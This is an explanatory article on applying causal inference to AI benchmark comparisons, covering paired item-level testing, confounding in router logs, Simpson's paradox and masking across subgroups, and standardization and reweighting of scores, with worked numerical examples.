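# Causal inference for comparing AI models and benchmark subgroups

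## What is being compared, and what would make the comparison causal?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with what would happen if someone acted differently, such as if a patient took a drug or a company switched to another AI model. It matters for AI evaluation because evaluators mostly compare models by their average scores, which depend on the questions as well as the model.

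A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. In the simplest case, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the model's score is the average over all items. A subgroup is a subset of the items, such as those in one language or on one topic, or a subset of the users, such as women or speakers of a dialect. The composition of a set of results is the share of each kind of item in it.

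Take an invented benchmark of 200 items, half in English and half in Swahili.

| | English (100 items) | Swahili (100 items) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Model B | 84% | 76% | 80% |

The table allows three comparisons. The model gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same items, and it is zero over the whole benchmark. The subgroup gap is the difference between one model's scores on two parts of the benchmark, and it is 20 points for A and 8 for B. The difference in gaps is how much the model gap changes from one subgroup to the other. It is 12 points, because A leads by 6 points in English and trails by 6 in Swahili. The models are therefore not interchangeable for a product whose users write mostly in one language, even though their overall scores in the last column are equal.

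### Two answers to every item

Statisticians describe causal comparisons with potential outcomes. Write Y(a) for the score an item would get if model a answered it, and Y(b) for the score the same item would get from model b. Both belong to the item, whichever model in fact answers. Their difference is the effect, on that one item, of using a instead of b, and the average effect is

E[Y(a) − Y(b)]

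where E stands for the average over the population of items that the evaluator cares about. This is the estimand, the exact quantity that the evaluator wants to estimate. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, put the choice between large language models (LLMs) in this form, with the prompt as context, the model as treatment, and a score or a human annotation as outcome.

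The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses a vaccine to illustrate a basic difficulty of causal inference in medicine. A person either gets the vaccine or does not, so one of the two potential outcomes is always missing. Researchers get round this by assigning the vaccine at random. When they can't, they assume that vaccinated and unvaccinated people are alike once the analysis accounts for certain background factors. No data can verify that assumption, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person.

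In a benchmark run, the evaluator gives every item to both model a and model b and records both scores. Because both averages cover the same items, neither model can score higher by getting easier ones, and the evaluator doesn't need to assume that the models faced similar questions. The comparison still requires two conditions, which are easier to meet. First, answering one item must not change the answer to another. This holds if each item starts a fresh conversation, but it is doubtful for an agent that keeps notes between tasks. Second, Y(a) must refer to one definite way of running model a.

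On an automatically scored benchmark, both models can be scored on the same item, but this advantage disappears when the outcome is a person's reaction. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes a design for cases where answers are too long for people to rank side by side. Both models prepare an answer, and the user is shown one at random and rates it. The other answer gets no rating, so the causal comparison relies on the random choice.

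### Noise in a comparison on shared items

Testing two models on the same items prevents confounding by item difficulty, but chance can still affect the result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger, unwritten population of questions, and recommends testing the difference between two models item by item. A model that gets 52 of 100 true-or-false items right has not reliably beaten one that gets 50, since another hundred items of the same kind could easily have reversed the result.

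There is a second source of chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from which items are in the benchmark, and prediction variance comes from rerunning the model on the same item. Wang points out that doctors cannot measure the equivalent of prediction variance directly, because nobody can undo a treatment and try again. But an evaluator can rerun a model as often as the budget allows. When a model's score on an item varies between reruns, Y(a) is best read as the item's expected score over reruns.

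Comparing item by item helps because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The variance of the difference is

Var[A − B] = Var[A] + Var[B] − 2 Cov[A, B]

and the last term, the covariance, grows as the two models' results move together. Wang works this out for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. An analysis that ignores the pairing needs a gap of 11 percentage points before it counts as statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing the items brings the threshold down to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeated answers brings it to between 2 and 4. Many published gaps are smaller than 11 points, so the choice of analysis can decide whether there is a finding at all.

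Using more items and reruns reduces noise but not systematic error. Frauen and colleagues consider a case where the only scores come from an automated judge that favors long responses. Judging more examples would then give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### What else goes into a score

The condition that Y(a) refer to one definite way of running the model is hard to meet. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats a score as the product of a whole evaluation system, which includes the dataset, the prompting method, the text-generation settings, and the software and hardware. In its experiments, the same model scored anywhere from near zero to about 90%, depending on factors such as the question format, whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and how long an answer could be. The ranking of models sometimes reversed.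 A model could also answer a question correctly but fail on a slightly reworded version.

These figures are extremes across settings, so they do not measure the typical discrepancy between two careful laboratories. They do show that Y depends on the full configuration c as well as the model a, so Y(a) is shorthand for Y(a, c). If one laboratory reports Y(a, c) and another reports Y(b, c′), the difference reflects both the change of model and the change of configuration.

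The paper's remedy, which it calls LLM evaluatology, is to vary the settings together in a planned experiment and estimate how much each contributes, alone and in combination. BenchCouncil's *LLM Evaluatology*, a leaderboard built on the method, samples configurations of ten components and presents the resulting rankings as measures of "intrinsic" capability. "Intrinsic" is too strong, because an average over configurations depends on weights that somebody chose, and a user who will run the model in only one configuration may care more about the result for that one. Holding c fixed for both models is enough for a clean comparison, but the result applies to that c. For instance, a tight limit on answer length penalizes whichever model writes more.

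### Nobody assigns a question to Swahili

A subgroup gap needs more care than a model gap because an evaluator can give any item to either model, but doesn't assign a question its language or a patient their sex. Model A's 20-point gap between English and Swahili is a valid description, but calling it the effect of language requires specifying what the same item would have been in the other language. If the Swahili items are translations of the English ones, the content stays roughly fixed, and the gap reflects the language and the quality of the translation. If the Swahili items come from Kenyan school exams and the English ones from American exams, the gap also reflects differences in curriculum and exam difficulty.

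The same goes for a medical benchmark with male and female patients. An evaluator can intervene on the text by changing "man" to "woman" in a case description, but this doesn't show how the model performs on the different illnesses that men and women bring to a doctor.

The difference in gaps is part causal and part descriptive. Switching from A to B would gain 6 points on average on the Swahili items, because both models answered all of them. But the table doesn't show why switching raises the score in Swahili and lowers it in English. A descriptive gap still matters, because it can mean worse answers for Swahili speakers, whatever the cause.

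### Confounders, mediators, colliders and overlap

Causal diagrams help evaluators state their assumptions. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Suppose a company uses a router, a program that decides whether a small or a large model answers each query. The company logs each query's topic and difficulty, which model answered, how long the answer was, and whether it was correct.

A confounder affects both which model an item goes to and how well the item is answered:

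```
model ← difficulty → correctness
```

Suppose both models correctly answer 90% of easy queries and 50% of hard ones. The router sends the small model 80 easy queries and 20 hard ones, and the large model 20 easy and 80 hard. In the log, the small model scores 82% and the large one 58%, a 24-point gap even though the models are equally good. If the large model had answered all 200 queries, it would have scored 70%. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* defines confounding as this kind of mismatch between the result among cases that happened to get a treatment and the result if everyone got it. A confounder can also produce Simpson's paradox, in which an overall comparison contradicts the comparison within every subgroup.

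A mediator is a factor through which the cause produces its effect:

```
model → answer length → correctness
```

If the large model makes fewer mistakes because it writes out its working, comparing only answers of equal length would remove part of its real advantage. A customer gets the long answers along with the model, and so wants the total effect. Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025), in *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, give the total effect as a case where controlling for a mediator is inappropriate. A developer may instead want to know whether the large model has some advantage apart from its long answers, which is a reason to hold length fixed.

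A collider is a common effect of two factors:

```
model → answer length ← difficulty
```

Now suppose that both models answer all 200 queries, so difficulty is not a confounder, and that length has no effect on correctness. The large model gives long answers to every query, while the small model gives them only to hard queries. An analyst discards the short answers because they look like failed runs. The large model then scores 70% on all its answers, and the small model scores 50% on the hard queries that remain. The filter alone created this 20-point gap. The textbook has a medical version, in which two unrelated diseases look negatively linked among hospital patients because either one is enough to get a person admitted.

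Answer length was a mediator in one diagram and a collider in the other, and in a real log it may well be both. So there can be no list of variables that are always safe to adjust for, because the right choice depends on the arrows. Leeb and colleagues want evaluators to draw those arrows openly, even when the diagram is only a rough approximation. They note that one reason researchers hold back is that causal language gives reviewers more assumptions to challenge. But an analyst who adjusts for length without a diagram still makes the same assumptions and doesn't state them.

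Overlap is the condition that every kind of item in the target mix, the composition for which the evaluator wants to know the score, occurs on both sides of the comparison. Here it fails for law:

```
history → small or large model → correctness
law     → large model only     → correctness
```

For every topic in the target mix, each model must have a probability above zero of receiving a query on that topic. The log contains no answers by the small model to law questions, and weighting its history answers cannot make up for that. The company can run the small model on some law questions or limit its claim to history. Running both models on every benchmark item guarantees overlap for the kinds of item in the benchmark, but neither model will have a law score if the benchmark contains no law questions.

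### Four questions a user may have

"Which model is better?" can stand for several questions, each with its own estimand.

A buyer usually wants to know which model does better on the buyer's own tasks, and does not need to know why. The estimand is E[Y(a) − Y(b)], with the average taken over the target mix. If nine in ten of the buyer's queries are in Swahili and the invented benchmark's items resemble them, model A would score 72% and model B 76.8%, so B is the better purchase even though the two models score the same on the benchmark overall.

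Another question is which model is better at equal difficulty. When both models answered the same items, they already faced equal difficulty, though the gap between their scores can still vary from easy items to hard ones. The question matters more when the items differ, as they do in the router's log or between two subgroups. The estimand compares scores within each level of difficulty, so it requires a measure of difficulty that does not just restate the scores being compared.

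To test whether a model treats like cases alike, we compare its answers to two versions of a prompt that differ in a single detail, such as a job applicant's name. The estimand is the average change in the answer when that detail changes. Average scores for different groups of users cannot show whether this effect exists. A model might score equally well for two groups and still change its advice when only the name changes, and a gap in average scores might come entirely from the groups asking about different things.

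The hardest of the four questions is why a gap exists. Here the treatment is a change in how developers built the model. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, start from a training recipe, meaning everything controllable about training, from the architecture and the data to the random seeds. They define the effect of a change as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for that recipe. The ideal experiment would train the model both ways, but that costs too much for the largest models. Researchers therefore often compare existing models, which differ in many respects at once. For example, König and colleagues note that newer model families reach a given benchmark score with much less computation than older ones. Better architectures might explain this, but so might changes in training data, which was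 increasingly tuned to resemble benchmark tasks over the same years, so time confounds the comparison. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* treats another variable, the base model from which developers derive several others, as a common confounder of benchmark scores. An evaluator who runs two models on ten thousand shared items can therefore be nearly certain which one to use for such items without knowing which difference in their training made it better.

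## How can an overall score contradict every subgroup?

In the earlier router example, the two models were equally good, and an uneven split of the queries made one look better. An uneven split can also make the better model look worse. Suppose a router gives a large model and a small model 1,000 tasks each, with these results:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 190 of 200 (95%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 670 of 1,000 (67%) |
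| Small model | 720 of 800 (90%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

The large model leads by 5 points on easy tasks and by 10 on hard ones, yet it trails by 15 overall because the two models were tested on different mixes of tasks. Most of the large model's tasks were hard, which pulls its overall score down towards 60%, while most of the small model's were easy, which pulls its overall score up towards 90%.

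When an overall score contradicts every subgroup, the effect is called Simpson's paradox. Karl Pearson and George Yule described such effects around 1900, and the name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The disagreement has to hold in every subgroup, not just some, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simpson's Paradox* (2021).

The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes routers that work as in the table, sending simple queries to small models and complex ones to large models. Commercial routers may not do this, as *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) lists "difficulty blindness" as a prevalent pattern in them. If a router ignored difficulty completely, hard tasks would make up about the same share of each model's work, so difficulty could not cause a reversal, although topic still might.

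### Why it cannot happen on the same items

Let w_k be the share of items in subgroup k, and let a_k and b_k be the two models' scores there. If both models answer the same items, the shares are the same for both, so the totals are A = Σ w_k a_k and B = Σ w_k b_k. Subtracting one from the other gives

A − B = Σ w_k (a_k − b_k)

The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so the overall gap is a weighted average of the subgroup gaps and lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If model a leads in every subgroup, A must therefore be greater than B. If both models in the table had the same mix of easy and hard tasks, the large model would lead by 5 to 10 points, whatever the mix.

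This subtraction no longer works when the models have different shares of easy tasks. If p is the large model's share and q is the small model's, their overall scores in percent are 60 + 35p and 50 + 40q. With q at 0.8, the small model scores 82%, and the large model falls behind whenever p is below about 0.63. Shares of 80% for the small model and 60% for the large one are therefore enough to put the small model ahead, even though the two mixes aren't mirror images.

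A reversal also requires the two models' ranges of subgroup scores to overlap. If the large model's worst subgroup score were higher than the small model's best, no mix of subgroups could give the large model the lower overall score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. That figure is weak evidence that reversals are rare in a router's log, because a router that sorts by difficulty creates the imbalance a reversal requires.

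The proof assumes that each item belongs to the same subgroup for both models. This is true when items are grouped by language, but not always when they are grouped by answer length, because one model can give a short answer to an item and the other a long one. The share of items in each subgroup can then differ between the models even though the items are identical. Something similar happened with the SAT, an American college admission test. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score rose from 501 to 516, while the average fell among students at every level of school grades. Schools had become more generous with grades, so the best students at each level moved up to the next one, which lowered the average of the level they left.

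When evaluators report odds ratios instead of percentage points, the overall figure can also lie outside the range of the subgroup figures. Suppose one model scores 90% on easy items and 50% on hard ones, and another scores 50% and 10%. The better model's odds of success are 9 times as high in both subgroups. If half the items are easy, the models' totals are 70% and 30%. The better model still leads, but the overall odds ratio is only about 5.4.

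### Where the mix differs

Two models can end up with different mixes of items even without routing. A run may crash partway through a benchmark, leaving one model without results on the last topics. An evaluator may exclude refusals or timeouts, and if a slow model mostly times out on hard items, its remaining items are easier than the other model's. One lab may average over all items while another averages over topics, which gives small topics more weight.

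Benchmarks also change between versions. A new model tested on a version with a larger share of hard items can score lower than its predecessor did on the old version, despite being better at every kind of item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from baseball, in which batters seem to strike out more often than they used to even though they have become better at hitting difficult pitches. Pitchers may be throwing difficult pitches more often.

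One model's scores on two subgroups come from different items, so the mix of items can always differ. A model could do better in Swahili than in English on both easy and hard questions and still have a lower overall Swahili score, if a larger share of the Swahili questions are hard.

### Which figure is right?

Both totals in the router table describe the log accurately. The small model solved 82% of the tasks it received. But a company choosing between the models wants to know how each would do on the same tasks, and that depends on why their task mixes differ.

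We have assumed so far that the router estimated each task's difficulty and then picked a model. Difficulty is then a confounder, so we should trust the comparisons within each difficulty level, which show that the large model is better. This conclusion assumes that the router's choice depended on nothing else that affects success. If the router could distinguish difficulty more finely than the labels "easy" and "hard", the large model's hard tasks were probably harder than the small model's, in which case its real lead is larger than the table shows.

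Now keep every number and change the story. The company assigns 2,000 tasks at random, and the two columns stand for short and long sessions instead of easy and hard tasks. The large model tends to turn a task into a long session, and long sessions fail more often:

```
model → session length → success
```

Session length is a mediator here. The large model does better in both short and long sessions, but a company that picks it also gets more long sessions. On comparable tasks, the large model succeeds 67% of the time overall, compared with 82% for the small model, so the small model is the better choice.

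No statistical test of the table can distinguish these explanations, because either causal structure could have produced the same data. The analyst has to know how the tasks were assigned and what came first.

The best-known real case is a 1975 study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. *The Simpson and Bias Amplification Paradoxes* (Elazar, 2024) shows that 44% of men and 35% of women were admitted overall. In departments that were easy to enter, the rates were 62% for men and 80% for women, and in hard ones they were 26% and 27%. Women's overall rate was lower because they applied more often than men to the departments that rejected most applicants.

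If an applicant's gender influences which department they apply to, department is a mediator, and the usual advice is not to hold it fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends holding it fixed here because the question was whether departments discriminated, which concerns only the direct effect of gender on admissions decisions. Someone asking why fewer women reach graduate school would also need to include the effect of gender through the choice of department.

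Weinberger (2023), in *The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police*, goes further and argues that a difference in rates is no evidence of discrimination without assumptions about its causes. He is criticizing benchmark tests in policing research, which compare actual police stops with the number expected without discrimination.

His main example is a hypothetical population of 100,000 black and 100,000 white people, with 15,000 and 10,000 criminals respectively. Police stop 10,000 black people and 5,000 white people. Dividing stops by criminals gives 0.67 for black people and 0.5 for white people, so black people seem to face more stops than crime rates can explain. But suppose that police stop people only in public spaces, which 40,000 black people and 20,000 white people use. Stopping a quarter of the people there without regard to race would produce the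 same numbers of stops.

Adjusting for the use of public spaces may not show whether the stops are discriminatory either. Weinberger considers a case in which race affected where families could get mortgages, so more black families live in neighborhoods where people spend time in public. If concentrating stops in those neighborhoods is discriminatory, the adjustment removes part of the discrimination the researcher wanted to measure. Equal overall stop rates don't prove fairness, since police could stop minorities at a higher rate in every district of a city and still stop them at the same rate as everyone else across the whole city.

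This strict standard is hard for defendants to meet because the police need not disclose how they choose whom to stop. Some legal scholars therefore want American courts to give defendants access to police records based on a disparity alone. Weinberger shares their aim, but would have the defense propose a causal model and let the prosecution reply with its own. An evaluator who finds that an AI model is less accurate for one group of users is in a better position than those defendants, because the evaluator can usually run more tests on the model.

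### When an average hides opposite changes

An overall score can mislead without contradicting every subgroup. On the invented English and Swahili benchmark, models A and B tied overall, although A was better in English and B in Swahili. This is called masking, because the average hides opposite differences. It can occur even when both models answer the same items, and changing the weight of each language doesn't remove it, because A is still better in English and worse in Swahili. The remedy is to report the scores for each subgroup.

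Model rankings often differ between subgroups. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) finds that 29.5% of model pairs swap order between science questions and questions on art and sports.

It is easy to confuse masking with Simpson's paradox. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three language models to avoid gender bias and then checked for bias spillover, meaning unintended changes in how the models treat other attributes, such as age or religion. They used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social bias. Half of its questions are ambiguous: the text doesn't contain the answer, and the correct choice is "unknown" or something equivalent. The other half supply enough information to answer. Accuracy on questions about physical appearance changed as follows, in percentage points:

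| | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |

The table shows masking, although Paraschou and colleagues describe their findings as an instance of Simpson's paradox. Accuracy fell on one kind of question and rose on the other, and the overall change lies in between. In a reversal, accuracy would fall on both kinds but rise overall, which cannot happen when the mix is fixed at half and half.

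The mix of questions changed slightly because the accuracies cover only answers in a valid format. Mistral gave valid answers to 1,471 of the 1,576 appearance questions before the training and 1,575 after it. But the share of ambiguous questions among those with valid answers fell only from 51.5% to 50.0%, far too little to explain the pattern.

After training on gender, all three models more often picked a person without evidence when the question concerned appearance. This need not mean stronger prejudice about appearance, since accuracy doesn't distinguish a stereotyped guess from any other wrong guess. The training may also have made the models more likely to name someone, which would raise accuracy on clear questions and lower it on ambiguous ones.

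An overall score can also mask changes on individual items. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) studied Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two models gave the better answer. She kept 500 prompts and both models' answers fixed and varied only the judge. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the overall score by 0.18 points on a 100-point scale but changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 38.3% of prompts. Changes in favor of one model almost exactly offset changes in favor of the other.

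About half of that 38.3% would be expected from running the original judge twice. Yorke made the comparison with Gemini in May 2026, and when she repeated the GPT-4.1 run in August, outcomes changed on about 19% of prompts. Most of the changes under Gemini were into or out of a tie, and the winner switched on only 7.9% of prompts.

Three runs of the GPT-4.1 judge on one day in October, with nothing changed between them, gave overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Yet pairs of runs differed on an average of 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

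The overall score is therefore steady enough to compare these two models, but one run is not reliable enough for a developer who uses single verdicts as training data or to flag bad answers. Yorke deliberately chose two nearly tied models, so close calls are probably more common here than between models of very different quality.

### Benchmarks dominated by one topic

If most of a benchmark's items are on one topic, a model that is good at that topic can score well overall despite weaknesses elsewhere. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony to detect this. They first sort a benchmark's items into k clusters, putting items together when the model assigns similar probabilities to the possible words of an answer. They then compute the model's accuracy a_i in each cluster, the cluster's share of items w_i, and the overall accuracy μ. Each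 cluster gets a mass

p_i = w_i K_i / Σ_j w_j K_j, with K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²)

so clusters count for less if they are small or if their accuracy is far from the overall accuracy. The number b controls how quickly the mass shrinks with that distance. Harmony is the entropy of these masses, a measure of how evenly they are spread, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = −(1/log k) Σ p_i log p_i

Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed items that closely resembled others. Accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high Harmony and often changed significantly on those with low Harmony. They take this as a sign that low-Harmony benchmarks give misleading overall scores. But they also removed more items from those benchmarks, up to half compared with as little as 5% elsewhere, and removing more items would tend to change accuracy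 more anyway.

Their leading example is weaker than it sounds. They describe ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, as "overwhelmed" by biology, but in their own breakdown biology makes up 24.1% of the items, behind general scientific principles at 32.6%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy in the seven clusters ranges only from 79.9% to 87.2%. The unweighted average of the seven is 84.2%, the same as the published overall score, so the composition of ARC-Easy makes no visible difference to this model's overall score.

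The contrasts are larger on a college physics test, where Qwen3-14B beats the smaller Qwen3-4B by 69.6% to 58.8% overall but loses to it on special relativity and electromagnetism. Judging from the percentages, these clusters have about 14 and 6 questions, and the smaller model leads by two questions in the first and one in the second.

Harmony also doesn't measure the gap between clusters when a benchmark consists of two clusters of equal size. Both are always equally far from the overall accuracy, so they get equal mass and Harmony is 1 however large the gap is. If the English and Swahili benchmark were grouped by language, Harmony would be 1 for both models, even though model A's scores in the two languages differ by 20 points. A table of subgroup scores and item counts would show this difference.

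Using Harmony also means treating an even spread of topics as the ideal, but the best spread depends on what the evaluator needs. A school that wants a model for biology lessons should give biology most of the weight, even if that lowers Harmony.

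## How do standardization and reweighting make scores comparable?

In the router's log, the large model trailed by 15 points because most of its tasks were hard. Standardization removes this distortion by averaging both models' subgroup scores with the same fixed shares. Statisticians call the subgroups in this calculation strata. If q_k is the share of stratum k in the target mix and s_k is a model's score in that stratum, the standardized score is

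S = Σ q_k s_k

If the target mix is half easy tasks and half hard ones, the large model, which scores 95% on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, has a standardized score of 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. The small model scores 90% and 50%, so its standardized score is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%.

Reweighting reaches the same figures item by item. Each item in stratum k gets the weight

w_k = q_k / p_k

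where p_k is the stratum's share of the items that the model in fact answered. Easy tasks made up 20% of the large model's log, so each of them counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, and each hard task counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. Its 190 successes on easy tasks then count as 475 and its 480 successes on hard tasks as 300, which makes 775 out of 1,000.

Averaging the subgroup scores is simpler when there are two strata. Weights are more useful when items differ in so many ways that few share a stratum, because an evaluator can still estimate how much more common each item would be in the target mix.

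### The target mix can decide the winner

The large model leads on both easy and hard tasks, so it scores higher under any target mix. In many other pairs, each model leads on one difficulty level. For example, model C might score 95% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, while model D scores 85% and 60%.

| Share of easy items | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63.5% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
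| 70% | 81.5% | 77.5% |

If e is the share of easy items, C's lead in percentage points is 10e − 10(1 − e) = 20e − 10, so C wins only if more than half the items are easy. The right row depends on what the models are for, so an evaluator can't choose it from the scores. Fixing the mix before seeing any results is best, because it prevents someone who prefers C from picking a mix that favors it.

Published benchmark scores usually weight subjects in one of two ways. A per-item average counts every question once, so a subject's weight depends on how many questions the benchmark's creators happened to collect for it. An equal-subject average gives each subject the same weight, so the score depends on how the creators divided the questions into subjects. Splitting biology into two subjects, for example, would double its weight relative to each other subject.

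A buyer would usually prefer a usage-based mix, with shares taken from a sample of real queries. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a bridge to illustrate how far a plain average can be from what users experience. The bridge's spans stand for gaps in a model's knowledge, and longer gaps mean larger errors. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters, their average length is 5 meters. But a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters.

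Gans concludes that users meet an AI model's weaknesses more often than its average score suggests, because in his economic model users' tasks are spread evenly over the whole range of possible tasks. If people mostly ask about topics that developers trained the AI model for, its usage-weighted score could be higher than the plain average. We can tell which is the case only from data on actual usage.

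*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) ranked 15 models under three weightings of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The first gave all subjects equal weight, the second gave all questions equal weight, and the third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The ranking was the same under all three. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6%, and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct came second each time, about 10 points behind.

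This is weak evidence that the choice of mix rarely matters. Llama scored higher than Mixtral in all 57 subjects, by 0.3 to 31.6 points, so no mix of those subjects could have put Mixtral ahead. The top five models were also at least 1.5 points apart under each mix, while adjacent models on a competitive leaderboard are often closer. None of the three mixes came from usage data, and Hait describes them as deliberately close to one another.

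### What has to be true

A standardized score estimates performance on the target mix only under certain assumptions. One is that the strata capture the task differences that affect both routing and scores. If the router sent the hardest of the hard tasks to the large model, 77.5% underestimates that model's performance.

Scores within a stratum must also carry over to the target. For example, a model's success rate on a benchmark's hard programming items has to match its success rate on the buyer's hard programming tasks. The two rates can differ if the benchmark consists of short, self-contained puzzles while the buyer's engineers work on a large, old codebase, or if the model saw the benchmark's answers during training.

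The last condition is overlap, which means that the model answered items from every stratum in the target mix. If it answered none from a stratum, p_k is zero and the weight q_k/p_k is undefined. Analysts often drop such a stratum, which changes the target mix, or merge it with a neighboring one, which assumes that the neighbor's score applies to both.

The driverless taxi company Waymo uses standardization to compare its cars with human drivers. Its taxis drive disproportionately in busy commercial areas, so a county's average crash rate is not a fair benchmark. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a study by Waymo researchers, divided three counties into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometers. They then calculated

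human benchmark = Σ m_k h_k / Σ m_k

where h_k is the number of human crashes per mile in cell k and m_k is the number of miles Waymo's cars drove there. The target mix is thus Waymo's own driving. The result estimates how often people would crash if they drove where Waymo's cars drive, which is a different question from how safe the cars would be everywhere people drive.

The adjustment raised the human crash rate by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on crash severity, and by 12% to 20% in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. An unadjusted comparison would therefore mostly have understated how well Waymo's cars did.

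Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) describes a newer version of the benchmark that also matches the time of day and the day of the week. People drive only 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., but their crash rate per mile in those hours is two to six times their average. Waymo's cars drive about four times that share of their miles overnight. Against this benchmark, they had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had, and 189 of the avoided crashes were between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

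Overlap was hardly a problem in the original study, because only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles were in cells without data on human mileage. Chen and colleagues left those cells out. The strata may not capture everything that matters, though, because one cell can contain both quiet streets and fast roads. TechSpot points out that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's miles were also driven without passengers, so there were fewer people in the car to be injured. Matching on place and time does not remove these differences.

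### Weighting costs precision

When a few items get large weights, the score depends heavily on them and becomes noisier. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

where the sums run over all items. It is the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision. If all weights are equal, it is just the number of items.

If a benchmark has 100 hard and 900 easy items and we reweight it to half and half, each hard item gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each easy item gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,778 ≈ 360. The 1,000 items count as about 360 because half of the score now depends on only 100 of them. In the router's log, where the split was less extreme, each model's 1,000 tasks count as 640.

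The formula assumes that results vary equally in every stratum, so the real loss can be larger or smaller than it gives. If a model gets 95% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, its reweighted score has a standard error (the typical chance error) of about 2.5 percentage points. If the benchmark had contained 500 items of each kind, the standard error would have been 1.2 points.

Hait therefore recommends choosing items to match the target mix from the start, when possible, and using the effective sample size mainly to check existing data. With a fixed budget and equal costs per item, the classical rule is to draw items from each stratum in proportion to q_k σ_k, where σ_k is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' results, so strata where this difference varies more get more items.

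Hait also simulated how many paired evaluations it takes to establish that Llama beats Mixtral on MMLU, using a strict method that keeps a separate margin of error for each subject. Under the per-item mix, sampling equally from all subjects took a median of 33,085 evaluations, and sampling in proportion to the target mix took 25,485, or 23% fewer. Under the science-heavy mix, however, proportional sampling took slightly more than equal sampling (29,885 against 29,285).

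### When items drop out

Evaluators can't always control which items end up in their sample, because some may be lost. Post-stratification corrects such a sample by weighting the items after collection so that each stratum counts according to its known share. Pollsters do this when too few young people answer a survey.

In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) studied whether a user's writing style affects how well models answer. They used a language model to rewrite the prompts of three benchmarks in the styles of 1,200 invented people of varying education, age, occupation and other traits. They then discarded rewrites that no longer contained the information needed for the answer. The model also refused to rewrite some prompts, including 21% of those in CosmosQA, a test of common sense. If hard prompts are more likely to drop out, the remaining ones are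 easier than the original benchmark, which could hide a drop in scores caused by an unusual style.

To correct for this, Truong and colleagues first averaged ten models' scores on each original prompt and used a clustering algorithm to sort the prompts into ten strata by that average. They then calculated each model's score on the surviving rewrites in each stratum and weighted it by the stratum's share of the original benchmark.

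They found sizable differences between styles. Qwen-3-32B's accuracy on CosmosQA was 78% for the best quarter of the invented people and 73% for the worst. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming, it was 18% and 12%, respectively. These gaps are extremes, since the researchers picked the two groups by how well models had scored on them.

This risks circularity because the ten models that defined difficulty are also the ones the study evaluates. In an extreme case, this can erase every difference between models. Suppose only one model answered each task in a router's log, and an analyst calls a task easy if the answer was right and hard if it was wrong. Every model then scores 100% on easy tasks and 0% on hard ones, so they all get the same standardized score.

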